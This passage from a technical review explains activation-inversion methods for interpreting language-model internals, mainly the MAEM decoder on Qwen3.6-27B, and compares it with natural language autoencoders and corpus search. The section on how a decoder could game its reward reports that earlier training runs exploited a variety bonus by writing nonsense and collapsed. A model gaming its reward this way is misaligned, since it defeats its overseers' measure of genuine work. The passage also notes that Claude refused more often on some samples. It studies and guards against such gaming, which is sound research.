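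Here $v$ is the activation and $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. This formula doesn't measure the activation that the decoder's own text would produce. It also treats every source token alike, so a poor guess at "John" is penalized no more than an equally poor guess at "today".

A decoder trained this way can still learn to write varied texts. If many sentences produced the same activation, it would do best by giving each of them some probability. Huang and colleagues use this to argue that their samples are representative, since a decoder that ignored a whole group of inputs would have a high loss on that group. They also checked this in one case study by enumerating the inputs. In practice, though, the decoder usually sees only one text for each activation. The noise that Huang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues added makes neighbouring activations harder to tell apart, but it gives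 the decoder no feedback on how closely its own texts reproduce the target activation.

Copying also requires a source text, and many directions that researchers want to interpret don't have one. For example, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations down into a large set of learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. No single text produced a given feature, but some texts activate it more strongly than others.

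### Scoring a text with the subject model

De Schamphelaere and colleagues call their decoder a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel, or MAEM. For a direction $v$ and a text $x$, the score is

$$s(v, x) = \max_{1 \le t \le |x|} \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the subject model's residual stream at token $t$. The subject model is Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in April 2026, and the method reads its residual stream after layer 42. The subject model's weights stay fixed throughout, and it reads the text without any injected vector. The decoder therefore can't improve its score by changing the scorer or by passing information outside the text.

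The formula takes the maximum over tokens, so one good match anywhere in the text is enough. MAEM uses this rule to train the decoder. Huang and colleagues used it only after training, to filter samples by whether they belonged to the ε-preimage.

### Two stages of training

The decoder begins with supervised training on 8 million direction-text pairs. Half of the directions are activations from English web text, each paired with the 8 to 64 tokens that produced it. The other half are SAE directions. For each feature, an SAE has an encoder direction that detects the feature and a decoder direction that helps rebuild the activation, and the training set contains 2 million of each. Since these directions have no source text, the researchers paired them with the web passages that activate the feature most strongly. They kept a passage only if the feature still fired when the subject model read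 that passage on its own.

This stage is still copying. Reinforcement learning then runs for 300 steps with no target texts at all. In each step, the decoder receives 2,048 directions and writes eight texts for each, or 16,384 texts in total. Half of the directions come from corpus activations and half from the SAE, again split equally between encoder and decoder directions. The corpus activations can now depend on up to 2,048 tokens of context. For a text of $n$ tokens, the reward is

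$$R(v, x) = \max_{n-16 < t \le n} \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big) - 0.00025 \, \max(0,\, n - 8)$$

Only the last 16 tokens count, so the match has to come near the end of the text. The final term is a length penalty, which is 0.014 for a 64-token text and 0.046 for a text of the maximum length, 192 tokens. The penalty is small compared with typical scores, but it makes extra tokens worthwhile only if they improve the match.

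Training compares the eight texts written for one direction. If their rewards are $R_1, \dots, R_8$, the advantage of text $i$ and the loss for each of its tokens are

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j, \qquad L_{i,t} = -\min(\rho_{i,t}, 5)\, A_i \log \pi(x_{i,t} \mid x_{i,<t}, v)$$

Lowering this loss makes a text more likely if it scored above its group's average and less likely if it scored below. The ratio $\rho$ is needed because texts can come from a copy of the decoder that is up to two updates old. It is a token's current probability divided by its probability under that older copy, and the cap of 5 stops any one token from dominating an update. Training treats the capped ratio as a constant.

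A text about John's dog could now receive the same reward as the original sentence, provided the subject model responds to both in the same way. But reinforcement learning rewards each text for its own match, so it no longer penalizes the decoder for leaving out a whole group of suitable inputs.

### Subtracting the average activation

Raw cosine similarity exaggerates how alike two activations are, because activations at the same layer share a large common component. Write $\mu$ for the average activation, and let two activations be $\mu + a$ and $\mu + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the parts specific to each text. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular to each other and to $\mu$, the texts have nothing specific in common, yet their raw similarity is

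$$\cos(\mu + a,\, \mu + b) = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert a\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2}}$$

This equals 0.5 if all three vectors have the same length, and 0.8 if $\mu$ is twice as long as the other two. The tests on activations therefore use a centred score, which would be zero for this pair:

$$s_\mu(v, x) = \max_t \cos\big(v - \mu,\, h_t(x) - \mu\big)$$

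The researchers took $\mu$ from the training data and didn't refit it to the test targets. They also subtracted $\mu$ from target activations before injecting them into the decoder, so $v - \mu$ replaces $v$ in the injection formula from the previous section. They injected SAE directions without subtracting $\mu$.

The training reward used raw cosine. The shared component adds a similar amount to every text's reward, and subtracting the group average removes most of it. The raw and centred scores can still rank texts differently, so the test measures nearly, but not exactly, what training optimised.

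### Results on held-out activations

For the main test, De Schamphelaere and colleagues drew 512 activations from random positions in web documents outside the training data. They removed 26 whose surrounding text overlapped too much with the training text, which left 486. The decoder wrote 64 texts of up to 64 tokens for each remaining activation.

To estimate the best of $k$ samples, they averaged over every possible choice of $k$ from the 64. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest as $s_{(1)}, \dots, s_{(64)}$, the estimate is

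$$s^{(k)} = \sum_{j=k}^{64} \frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{64}{k}} \, s_{(j)}$$

The fraction is the probability that $s_{(j)}$ is the highest score in a random set of $k$.

| Method | Targets | Average centred score |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM, one sample | 486 | 0.759 |
| MAEM, best of 8 | 486 | 0.822 |
| MAEM, best of 64 | 486 | 0.850 |
| NLA, best of 2 | 486 | 0.612 |
| Corpus search, 10 million tokens | 486 | 0.572 |
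| Untrained copy of the subject model with the vector injected, best of 8 | 486 | 0.191 |
| Untrained copy without the vector, best of 8 | 486 | 0.175 |
| EPO | 64 | 0.396 |
| GCG | 64 | 0.390 |

The untrained copy did barely better with the target vector than without it, so almost all of the decoder's ability came from training. The score of 0.175 is also a useful baseline, because eight texts can reach it by chance.

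For each target, corpus search keeps the 64-token window of existing text with the highest centred score, excluding windows from the target's own document. A single MAEM sample beat the best window on 92% of targets, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best of many samples. Going from 1 to 8 samples added 0.063, while going from 8 to 64 added only 0.028.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, one that describes an activation in prose and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method. For this test, the researchers ran the NLA's descriptions through the subject model as if they were ordinary texts. The descriptions averaged 176 tokens and MAEM's samples averaged 47, so two descriptions contain about as much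 text as eight samples. The best of four descriptions averaged only 0.651.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) and EPO (evolutionary prompt optimisation) need no trained decoder. Each starts from 32 random tokens. At every step, it uses gradients to find token substitutions that might raise the score, tries a batch of them on the subject model and keeps the best. EPO also penalises unlikely text and works on three strings at once, each with a different penalty. Both methods tried about 77,000 candidates per target but did worse than corpus search on at least 80% of the 64 targets. On the same targets, MAEM averaged 0.746 with one sample and 0.812 with the best of eight.

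MAEM's texts still leave part of each activation unmatched. If the cosine similarity is $c$, the share of the target's squared length that lies along the text's activation is $c^2$, which is 58% at a score of 0.759 and 72% at 0.850. Huang and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.9 for GPT-2 small and relaxed it to 0.75 for GPT-2 XL. Their similarities weren't centred, so the same score may represent a closer match here. Part of the shortfall may come from context length, because a target could depend on more than 500 tokens of its document, and each sample had at most 64 tokens to reproduce the effect.

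### One target in detail

De Schamphelaere and colleagues show samples for four targets, which they drew at random from those with middling scores. One comes from a news article that quotes a researcher on how much breast milk varies. The passage ends with "milk from different mothers contained", and the target is the activation at "contained".

| Source of the text | Excerpt | Centred score |
|---|---|---|
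| MAEM | "different mothers' guts contained different bacteria" | 0.88 |
| MAEM | "guts from different mothers contained different bacteria" | 0.87 |
| MAEM | "different mothers' guts contained different bacteria" | 0.87 |
| MAEM | "guts from different women contained different bacteria" | 0.87 |
| NLA, best of 4 | "Different women's milk contained" | 0.58 |
| Corpus search | Best 64-token window | 0.47 |
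| EPO | "a transition zone containing both Tropical species" | 0.32 |

The MAEM rows are the four highest-scoring of 64 samples. All four report a finding that something varies a lot, then begin to describe what different women's bodies contained. An interpreter comparing them could reasonably conclude that the activation encodes this pattern and a biological topic.

The activation probably does encode milk, though the same interpreter might conclude otherwise because all four samples are about gut bacteria. The NLA had only the activation to work from, so it is unlikely to have produced "milk" by chance. Its text scored far lower overall but kept a detail that the closest samples lost. A high cosine similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that a text preserves every fact in the activation, and four samples can all contain the same wrong substitute.

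### Other languages, code and mathematics

MAEM was trained only on English web text and on an SAE's directions for English text. The researchers tested it on 21 other sources: nine web collections in eight languages (Chinese appears twice), eight programming languages and four sources of mathematics. For each source, they compared the best of eight MAEM samples with a search through up to 10 million tokens from that source. MAEM did better on 12 sources and worse on 7, and the other 2 were too close to call.

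| Source | MAEM, best of 8 | Search within the source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web text, for reference | 0.828 | 0.586 | +0.242 |
| Chinese, first collection | 0.809 | 0.626 | +0.183 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.773 | 0.601 | +0.172 |
| Russian | 0.803 | 0.671 | +0.131 |
| Python | 0.719 | 0.671 | +0.048 |
| Greek | 0.715 | 0.704 | +0.011, too close to call |
| SQL | 0.701 | 0.716 | −0.015 |
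| Thai | 0.742 | 0.791 | −0.049 |

Shell scripts were the other undecided source. MAEM also lost on Hindi, Go, Haskell, and the proof languages Lean and Isabelle. The largest deficit was 0.089, on Isabelle, but search had an unusual advantage there. For 38% of the Isabelle targets and 31% of the Lean ones, the text just before the target appeared word for word elsewhere in the search collection. That overlap was below 2% for Hindi and Thai, so it can't explain the losses there.

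Some of the narrower results could be chance. The researchers didn't adjust their confidence intervals for 21 comparisons, so about one would be expected to exclude zero even if no difference were real. Rust counts as a win with a margin of only 0.013. The researchers also subtracted an average taken from English text, so whatever Thai texts share with one another but not with English stays in the vectors. This may make any Thai passage look like a better match for a Thai target.

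Samples with good scores weren't always in the same language or format as the target. A language classifier identified the best sample as Greek for only 36% of Greek targets, compared with 84% for the passages that search found. For Czech, the figures were 60% and 85%. The classifier may struggle with short texts, but the best sample for at least one Czech target was in Polish. For a target in Python code that computes features of genetic sequences, MAEM wrote a numbered list of such features in prose. That sample scored 0.71, while the best Python window scored 0.53. The similarity seems to come from the subject matter and the list format, so the sample is little help in determining whether the activation encoded Python syntax.

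The "unseen" sources are those left out of the decoder's training. The decoder is a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, which had plausibly read all of them before the experiment began. The test shows that the inversion skill transfers to material the model already knows.

### How fair the comparison is

MAEM was trained on nearly the same measure that the test uses. Corpus search also selects directly for that measure, and GCG and EPO optimise the raw version of it, so their lower scores are evidence of how well they find inputs that match an activation. The NLA is at a disadvantage because its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation, and a good description of a passage about milk won't necessarily make the subject model respond as the passage did. Its lower score therefore doesn't mean its descriptions are less informative.

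The corpus was also small, at 10 million tokens. The researchers chose that size to match the roughly 10 million activations used to train MAEM, but collections of web text can be thousands of times larger. If the gain stayed at about 0.025 per doubling, search would need about 1.7 billion tokens to equal one MAEM sample on average, and about 10 billion to equal the best of eight. De Schamphelaere and colleagues don't make this extrapolation, since they measured the trend only between 1.25 million and 10 million tokens. But the result is evidence only against searching a corpus of about 10 million tokens.

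GCG and EPO might also do better with other settings. Each started from one random point per target and optimised the raw score. The centred score was computed only for the final strings. GCG led EPO by 0.034 on the raw score but had no lead on the centred score.

All the results come from one decoder, one subject model and one layer. They also don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the researchers didn't compare it with supervised training that used the same amount of computing. Earlier development runs, which trained small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters instead of the whole decoder, give some indication. In *MAEMM shared init*, ceselder, the account that also hosts the final MAEM, describes an adapter that had only learned to copy, from 23 million activations. Two runs continued from this adapter, each with further supervised training and then 100 steps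 of reinforcement learning. ceselder reports the run that used equal numbers of activations and SAE directions in *MAEMM cross-uplift arm acts_sae*, and a control run that used only activations in *MAEMM cross-uplift arm acts100*.

| Stage | Held-out activations, mixed run | Held-out activations, control run | SAE features, mixed run | SAE features, control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
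| After further supervised training | 0.325 | 0.310 | 0.404 | 0.222 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.518 | 0.493 | 0.805 | 0.427 |

The scores for activations are cosine similarities, and those for SAE features are normalised activation strengths. Both use the best of four samples, so they aren't comparable with the main results.

In the mixed run, reinforcement learning raised the score on activations by 0.193. Most of that gain made up for a drop during the further supervised training, and the final score was only 0.041 above the shared starting point. Including SAE directions in the training data had a clearer effect. The final score on SAE features nearly doubled, and the score on ordinary activations was also slightly higher, even though the mixed run used half as many ordinary activations.

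### How a decoder could game the reward

Running a sample through the subject model confirms that it produces a similar activation, but not that a person reading the sample would see why. GCG's strings, for example, reached 0.390, more than twice the floor, although they were about as improbable as random tokens. A decoder trained hard enough to raise its score could start producing similar text, particularly because only one token has to match and the rest of the text can be anything.

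Earlier versions of the project, developed in the *MAEMM* code repository, had a related problem. They gave a bonus for variety to texts written for the same direction when their activations differed from one another in ways unrelated to the target. The decoder could get this bonus by writing nonsense, which can vary in endless ways, and training collapsed. The developers fixed this by giving the bonus only to texts that passed a fluency check. Training also collapsed when it started from a decoder that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, so they went back to starting from the supervised decoder.

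The development code's example settings also include a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a length penalty of 0.001 per token on the cosine scale, four times as steep as the final one. The final MAEM has neither the variety bonus nor the drift penalty. Its texts were still about as fluent as ordinary web text after 300 steps, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues haven't tested how much further they could push the reward before the writing degrades.

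## Whether a reader can tell what the samples have in common

Running a sample through the subject model shows how closely its activation matches the target, but an interpreter has to decide which matches are close enough. The interpreter then has to find what the accepted texts, usually a few dozen, have in common, and assume that matching texts outside the sample share it too.

### Why an exact match is too strict

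*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts almost never produce exactly the same activation in a standard language model. "Injective" means that no two inputs lead to the same output. If a researcher set the threshold ε to zero, only the original text would almost always match, so the researcher has to choose a larger value.

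Their proof starts with two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the last token's final vector when the model has weights $\theta$. The squared distance between the two prompts' vectors is

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert_2^2$$

The model consists of smooth operations, so $h$ is real-analytic, meaning that near any point a power series gives its exact value. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a line has no area. For any pair of prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues can construct weights that give them different vectors, so $h$ isn't zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same vector.

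Training doesn't undo this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but almost never collapses a region with positive volume onto a set with zero volume. There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, randomly initialised weights and a finite number of plain gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and developers usually train large models with optimisers such as AdamW. Experiments partly address these differences. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two within $10^{-6}$ of each other in any model or layer. In a version of Llama-3.1-70B with weights rounded to 4 bits, the closest vectors were 0.005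 apart after the first layer and 3.975 apart after the last.

When ε is zero, the preimage of a last-layer residual stream activation contains only the original prompt and longer texts that begin with it. The longer texts are included because a token's activation doesn't depend on later tokens, and only one token has to match. All of these texts contain the entire prompt, so the method, read strictly, would imply that the activation encodes every word of it.

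Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that last-token states "faithfully encode the full input", which is true in the sense that someone with unlimited precision could recover the text. But the theorem holds if the vectors differ by any amount, whether or not later layers respond to the difference. In the addition model, for example, the activation at the plus sign varied from input to input, but the model barely used it. The theorem also applies only to the whole residual stream, not to the output of a single attention head.

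Even when only one input matches exactly, inputs that nearly match may not look like it. According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), language models are invertible only over a restricted set of inputs, and an arbitrary input generated to match a model's outputs may not resemble the original at all.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers exact prompts. It works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the stored activation there. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small's activations in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. But SIPIT needs the activation at every position, and the researchers leave recovery from a single activation to future work. An exact answer would be of little use to an interpreter anyway, because the interpreter already has the text.

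### Choosing how close is close enough

What counts as encoded therefore depends on the threshold. The activation encodes the whole prompt at a threshold of zero, and nothing at a threshold large enough for every text to qualify. The choice between raw and centred similarity also affects what counts as encoded.

Luo and colleagues justify using near matches by noting that the later layers are continuous, so nearby activations have nearly the same effect on them. Continuity guarantees that some distance is small enough, but it doesn't determine that distance, which may differ from site to site.

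One of Luo and colleagues' plots suggests a practical test, which is to check whether a reading holds across a range of distance thresholds. Such a reading is safer than one that appears only at the chosen threshold. For head L9H6 in GPT-2 small (head 6 in layer 9), they compared each sample's cosine distance from the target with whether it kept the name that the model should predict. Samples closer than 0.2 had a high and roughly constant probability of keeping it, so an interpreter would read the same name at any threshold below 0.2. They saw similar plateaus at other heads that carry the name reliably.

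With larger models, even MAEM's best samples often fall short of the similarity that Huang and colleagues required for GPT-2 small, so a strict threshold may leave no samples to read. The interpreter then has to use the closest texts available, even if later layers would not treat them as equivalent.

A researcher could use patching, instead of an arbitrary distance threshold, to decide which samples to keep. They would swap each sample's activation into the original run and keep the samples that leave the output unchanged. This would test whether a sample preserves what the model uses, but only for the outputs that the researcher chose to look at.

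### Correct samples can still be incomplete

A set of samples is correct if every text in it belongs to the ε-preimage. It is complete if every kind of text in the ε-preimage appears among the samples. A forward pass through the subject model can confirm only correctness. Confirming completeness would require listing every possible input, which is feasible only for toy tasks.

Even a perfect decoder misses some kinds of text by chance. If a kind makes up a share $p$ of the preimage, the probability that $n$ independent, unbiased samples contain none of it is

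$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^n$$

A set of 64 samples has about a 4% chance of containing no inputs of a kind that makes up 5% of the preimage ($0.95^{64} \approx 0.038$), and about a 53% chance for a kind that makes up 1% ($0.99^{64} \approx 0.526$). With eight samples, the chances are 66% and 92%. An interpreter needs 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one input of a kind that makes up 1% of the preimage.

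Rejected samples increase the chance of missing a kind of text. The GPT-2 XL decoder's rejection rate was 64%, so 64 attempts would leave about 23 usable texts, and the chance of missing a kind with a 5% share rises to about 31%. These calculations also assume that each text has a definite share. Researchers can count every sentence equally when they use templates, but for free text the share depends on which texts they consider likely inputs.

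A biased decoder can miss much larger groups. Suppose an activation encodes only "John", and 60% of the texts in its preimage are about John at work, 20% about John at home and 20% about John travelling. An unbiased decoder would almost never miss either of the smaller groups in 64 samples. But suppose the decoder produces texts about work more readily, and each of the other two groups gets only 1% of its samples. The chance that all 64 texts are about work is then $0.98^{64}$, or about 27%. In that case, they would all pass the distance check, and the interpreter would conclude that the activation encodes John's job.

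Missing samples always push a reading in this direction. If $S$ is a part of the preimage $P$, any property that all of $P$ shares is also common to all of $S$:

$$S \subseteq P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{shared}(P) \subseteq \text{shared}(S)$$

Leaving texts out can lengthen the list of properties the remaining texts share but never shorten it, so an incomplete set can make the activation look more specific than it is.

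The ten samples that Luo and colleagues print for head L7H9 may mislead a reader. The query is "After John and Mary went to the store, Mary give a drink to". It names Mary second, and its distance from the target is zero by definition, so the activation can't encode that Mary comes first. But the seven closest samples, all within about 0.11 of the target, name Mary first and someone else second. Someone who read only these would reasonably conclude that the head encodes Mary's position as the first name. None of the ten has the query's word order, but the samples that aren't printed may well include some that do.

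### Scoring a property chosen in advance

Luo and colleagues replaced the interpreter's overall impression with a number, the feature consistency rate. The researcher first writes a function $f$ that gives each input a label, such as the name that appears only once in the sentence. The rate is the probability that a sample has the same label as the input behind the activation:

$$\text{FCR}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},\hat{z}) \sim \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x;\hat{z})} \; \mathbb{1}\{f(x) = f(\hat{x})\}$$

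Here $\hat{x}$ is the original input, $\hat{z}$ is its activation and $\mathcal{D}$ is the test set. The last term is 1 if the labels agree and 0 if they don't. If John is the once-mentioned name in a sentence and in 18 of its 20 samples, that sentence contributes 0.9. The rate is the average of these values over the test set.

Because the formula compares samples with the original, it would rule out the false reading of L7H9, whose closest samples put Mary in a different place from the query. But it doesn't correct for a decoder that copies the original every time, which would score 1 on every property, including ones that the activation doesn't encode.

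The formula doesn't correct for chance agreement either. If a property has $m$ equally common labels, samples unrelated to the activation agree with the original $1/m$ of the time. That is negligible for a person's name but 50% for which of two names comes first, so rates for different properties aren't directly comparable.

On the name-completion task, Luo and colleagues measured two properties at the last token for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. For the name the model should predict, the five highest rates were at L9H6, L9H9, L10H0, L10H7 and L11H10. Wang and colleagues had already identified these through patching as heads that promote or suppress that name. For the repeated name, the high rates were in earlier layers, at heads such as L7H9 and L8H10. In the circuit Wang and colleagues described, those heads stop the model from predicting the repeated name. Luo and colleagues could therefore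 find the right heads from the rates without patching, but they knew which two properties to look for.

The measure's main weakness is that someone has to think of the properties first. Head L9H3 carries the item being given, but it does not have a high rate for either name, so a researcher who checked only the names would have concluded that it was empty. Luo and colleagues noticed the item by reading the samples, and they acknowledge that a person still has to come up with the properties. A language model can apply a label, as Gemma-2-2B did for the translation task, but only after someone has described it.

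### InverseScope and sparse autoencoders on RAVEL

Luo and colleagues also used the measure to compare InverseScope with SAEs on RAVEL, a dataset of prompts that each ask for one attribute of an entity. For example, "People in [City] usually speak" asks for a city's language. The task was to identify the requested attribute from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream at the last token.

To test InverseScope, Luo and colleagues drew a sample and compared it with RAVEL's templates. They took the attribute of the matching template as the answer, and counted the answer as wrong if no template matched. Accuracy on this test equals the feature consistency rate. For each SAE, they searched 100,000 activations for the single feature that best indicated each attribute, then took that feature's firing as the answer. One set of SAEs had 16,000 features each and was trained on general text. Luo and colleagues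 trained the other set, with 4,000 features each, on RAVEL.

InverseScope was more accurate than both sets of SAEs at every layer tested. The accuracy of InverseScope and the RAVEL-trained SAEs rose gradually with depth, while that of the general SAEs changed more abruptly. Luo and colleagues consider the gradual rise more plausible, since each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it.

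The result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks. The test allowed only one feature per attribute, but an attribute might be spread over several. InverseScope's decoder was trained only on RAVEL prompts, so nearly all its outputs fitted one of the templates. The RAVEL-trained SAEs had the same advantage in data, but they don't output templates. The test also checked whether the activation holds the question, which is visible in the prompt's wording, and not whether it holds the answer. Luo and colleagues' version of RAVEL measures only whether the information is present, while the original benchmark tests whether intervening on the model changes its behaviour.

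### Fluent text and recognisable concepts

A steering vector or an SAE feature has no original input to compare with, so the feature consistency rate doesn't apply. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* therefore tests whether another language model can work out the concept from the samples. For this to work, MAEM's output has to be readable, which the paper tests on 400 held-out activations.

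Gemma-4-31B, a model from another family, gave MAEM's texts about 8% higher probability per token than the passages that produced the activations. Picking the best of 64 samples raised the average similarity from 0.80 to 0.87 without making the text less fluent. Claude Sonnet 5 also compared each text with its source passage, and judged MAEM's text more coherent in about 17% of pairs and less coherent in about 33%. The rest counted as ties, including every pair where the verdict changed when their order was reversed. MAEM still did better than the untrained model's own continuations of the source text.

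The next test used steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's residual stream to push its output towards a concept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built a vector for each of 500 concepts by averaging the activations of 48 texts that express it and subtracting the average for 48 texts that don't. MAEM had never trained on such vectors. GPT-5.6 Sol then read the samples and tried to pick the concept from ten descriptions, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

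| Texts shown to the judge | Text concepts (334) | Code concepts (128) | Maths concepts (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM, one sample | 93.7% | 64.8% | 39.5% |
| MAEM, eight samples | 95.8% | 69.5% | 42.1% |
| NLA, eight descriptions | 92.8% | 67.2% | 50.0% |
| Corpus search, eight windows | 61.4% | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Output of the steered model, eight texts | 85.6% | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| New texts known to express the concept, eight | 99.4% | 82.8% | 50.0% |

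A single MAEM sample was nearly enough to identify a text concept, though MAEM's small lead over the NLA could be chance. MAEM's texts were about a quarter as long as the NLA's descriptions. Corpus search did much worse, even though it returned real text. For maths, the judge identified only half the concepts from genuine examples, so the low scores may reflect the concepts or the judge more than the decoder.

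Picking from ten descriptions is much easier than naming a concept without a list. In a related test on 119 vectors for behaviours and personality traits, MAEM scored 83.7% and the NLA 85.7%. One hand-picked sample for Machiavellianism describes printer cartridges as tools for getting in by any means, legal or not. The judge chose "Machiavellianism" from the list for all eight sets of samples, but a reader without the list might have guessed that the vector was about printers.

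The failures show how a reader can miss a property that every sample has. For the concept "structured lists", all 64 of MAEM's samples were lists, but the items were political, and the judge chose a concept that matched that content. For "past tense verbs", MAEM produced clauses such as "As officials sought", which the judge took for comparisons. Both sets of samples were arguably correct, but the judge focused on what the texts were about rather than the form they shared.

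### Firing a feature on demand

SAE features allow a test without a judge, since the SAE itself measures whether a text activates the feature. A feature has an encoder direction $v$ and an offset $b$, and its activation at token $t$ is

$$a_t = \max\big(0,\; \lVert v \rVert \, \lVert h_t \rVert \cos(v, h_t) + b\big)$$

where $h_t$ is the subject model's residual stream. A higher cosine similarity, which is what MAEM trains for, therefore raises the activation directly, as long as the length of $h_t$ doesn't shrink. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 512 features from an SAE with about 131,000, none of which the decoder had trained on. A feature "fires" when its activation passes a fixed threshold, which is low compared with the strongest activations.

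The best of eight samples activated the feature 89% of the time. It activated the feature more strongly than anything in 10 million tokens of web text 31% of the time, so the decoder can sometimes produce a clearer example than the corpus contains. For 33 of the 512 features (6.5%), none of the 64 samples activated the feature.

Most of the failures involved rare features. In the rarest quarter, the best of eight fired the feature 62% of the time, compared with at least 97% in the other three. For a second set of 512 features, from a larger SAE with about 2 million, the average over the four quarters was about 46%, so the 89% figure is specific to the first SAE. Features in a larger SAE may be narrower and therefore much harder to read this way, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

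Whether a reader can tell what the samples have in common also depends on the kind of feature. A language model sorted 1,953 features from the smaller SAE by what their web examples had in common. The table lists the named categories.

| What the feature responds to | Features | Not fired by any of eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| A topic | 191 | 1.6% |
| A word | 818 | 4.5% |
| A named entity | 120 | 14.2% |
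| A list or table | 103 | 25.2% |
| Numbers | 55 | 27.3% |
| A copy of earlier text | 32 | 34.4% |
| A template | 167 | 37.7% |

Features tied to a position in some structure fail far more often than those tied to a subject. Text that would fire them exists, since in a separate analysis of 1,998 features, those that MAEM missed had fired a median of 2,760 times in 60.8 million tokens of web text. On a group of 492 features, a language model given 16 of each feature's web examples wrote new text that fired 95.3% of the features, while MAEM, given only the direction, fired 88.8%. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone may not contain enough information about the surrounding context, in which case any method that reads single directions would struggle with the same features.

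They also trained the decoder on web text for the features it had missed. It gained 26 of the 1,998 features and lost 304.

### Why descriptions from samples are too narrow

One good text is enough to fire a feature, but describing the feature requires texts that cover everything it responds to. For this test, Claude Sonnet 5 read 16 examples for each feature, with the tokens that fired it marked, and wrote a description. It then used the description to sort 40 unseen passages of web text, half of which fired the feature. The main score averages the share of firing passages it accepted and the share of the others it rejected, because a description can fail by being too narrow or too broad.

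| Source of the examples | Accepted when the feature fires | Rejected when it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | 71% | 91% | 81% |
| MAEM, 16 strongest of 64 samples | 38% | 99% | 68% |
| MAEM, 16 most varied in wording | 40% | 98% | 69% |
| MAEM, 16 most varied in activation | 40% | 98% | 69% |
| NLA, four longer outputs | 37% | 96% | 67% |
| A description of some other feature | 7% | 94% | 50% |

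Descriptions based on MAEM's samples almost never gave false positives, but they missed 62% of the true cases. An incomplete set of samples should cause this error, because the samples share extra properties that end up in the description as requirements.

One feature fires on the language of scientific findings. Its web examples concern genes, a cancer drug and new variants, and the description written from them covers words such as "identified", "found" and "revealed" in research results. In each of MAEM's strongest samples, an analysis identified dozens of, or numerous, known items, mostly compounds. These samples activate the feature more strongly than the web examples do, but the description written from them is about computational analyses that uncover known and novel compounds. That description scored 62% on average, compared with 88% for the one based on web text.

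To measure how varied the samples are, De Schamphelaere and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set contains. An embedding model turns each of $k$ texts into a vector, and $K$ is the table of cosine similarities between them. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $K/k$, the score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

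The variety score runs from 1 for eight identical texts to 8 for eight texts with no similarity. MAEM's samples had a median score of 2.2 over 2,000 features, compared with 2.9 for the top web passages. NLA outputs scored 2.0, and a language model that wrote new examples after reading web passages scored 3.4, each on a smaller set of features. The researchers attribute MAEM's low score to its reward, which favours the closest match and gives no credit for variety.

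Low diversity among the samples is a plausible cause of the narrow descriptions, but the experiments don't establish it. Choosing the 16 most varied of the 64 samples raised the acceptance rate by only about two percentage points. That might be because all 64 show the same aspect of a feature, in which case no choice of 16 would help.

The test also favours corpus search. The unseen passages are web text, like the passages that corpus search supplies, and the researchers didn't run the reverse test with MAEM's texts as the unseen passages. The web examples were also longer, at about 1,020 tokens per feature compared with 545 for MAEM. Claude refused more often when asked to describe features from MAEM's samples than from web text, but counting every refusal as a guess changes the averages only slightly, to 66% and 81%.

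More variety wouldn't necessarily help, as the earlier training runs with a variety bonus showed. Three versions of the decoder that the researchers retrained on rare features had Vendi scores above 4, higher than any other source, but their texts for the same feature were hardly more alike than texts for different features.

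## Written descriptions in place of example inputs

With a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the interpreter doesn't have to work out what a set of samples has in common, because the NLA's decoder describes the activation in prose. If a second model can rebuild the activation from that description alone, the description must contain much of the information needed.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three of Anthropic's Claude models: Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They also used it to investigate odd behaviour in Opus 4.6, a frontier model, before its release.

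### From activation to text and back

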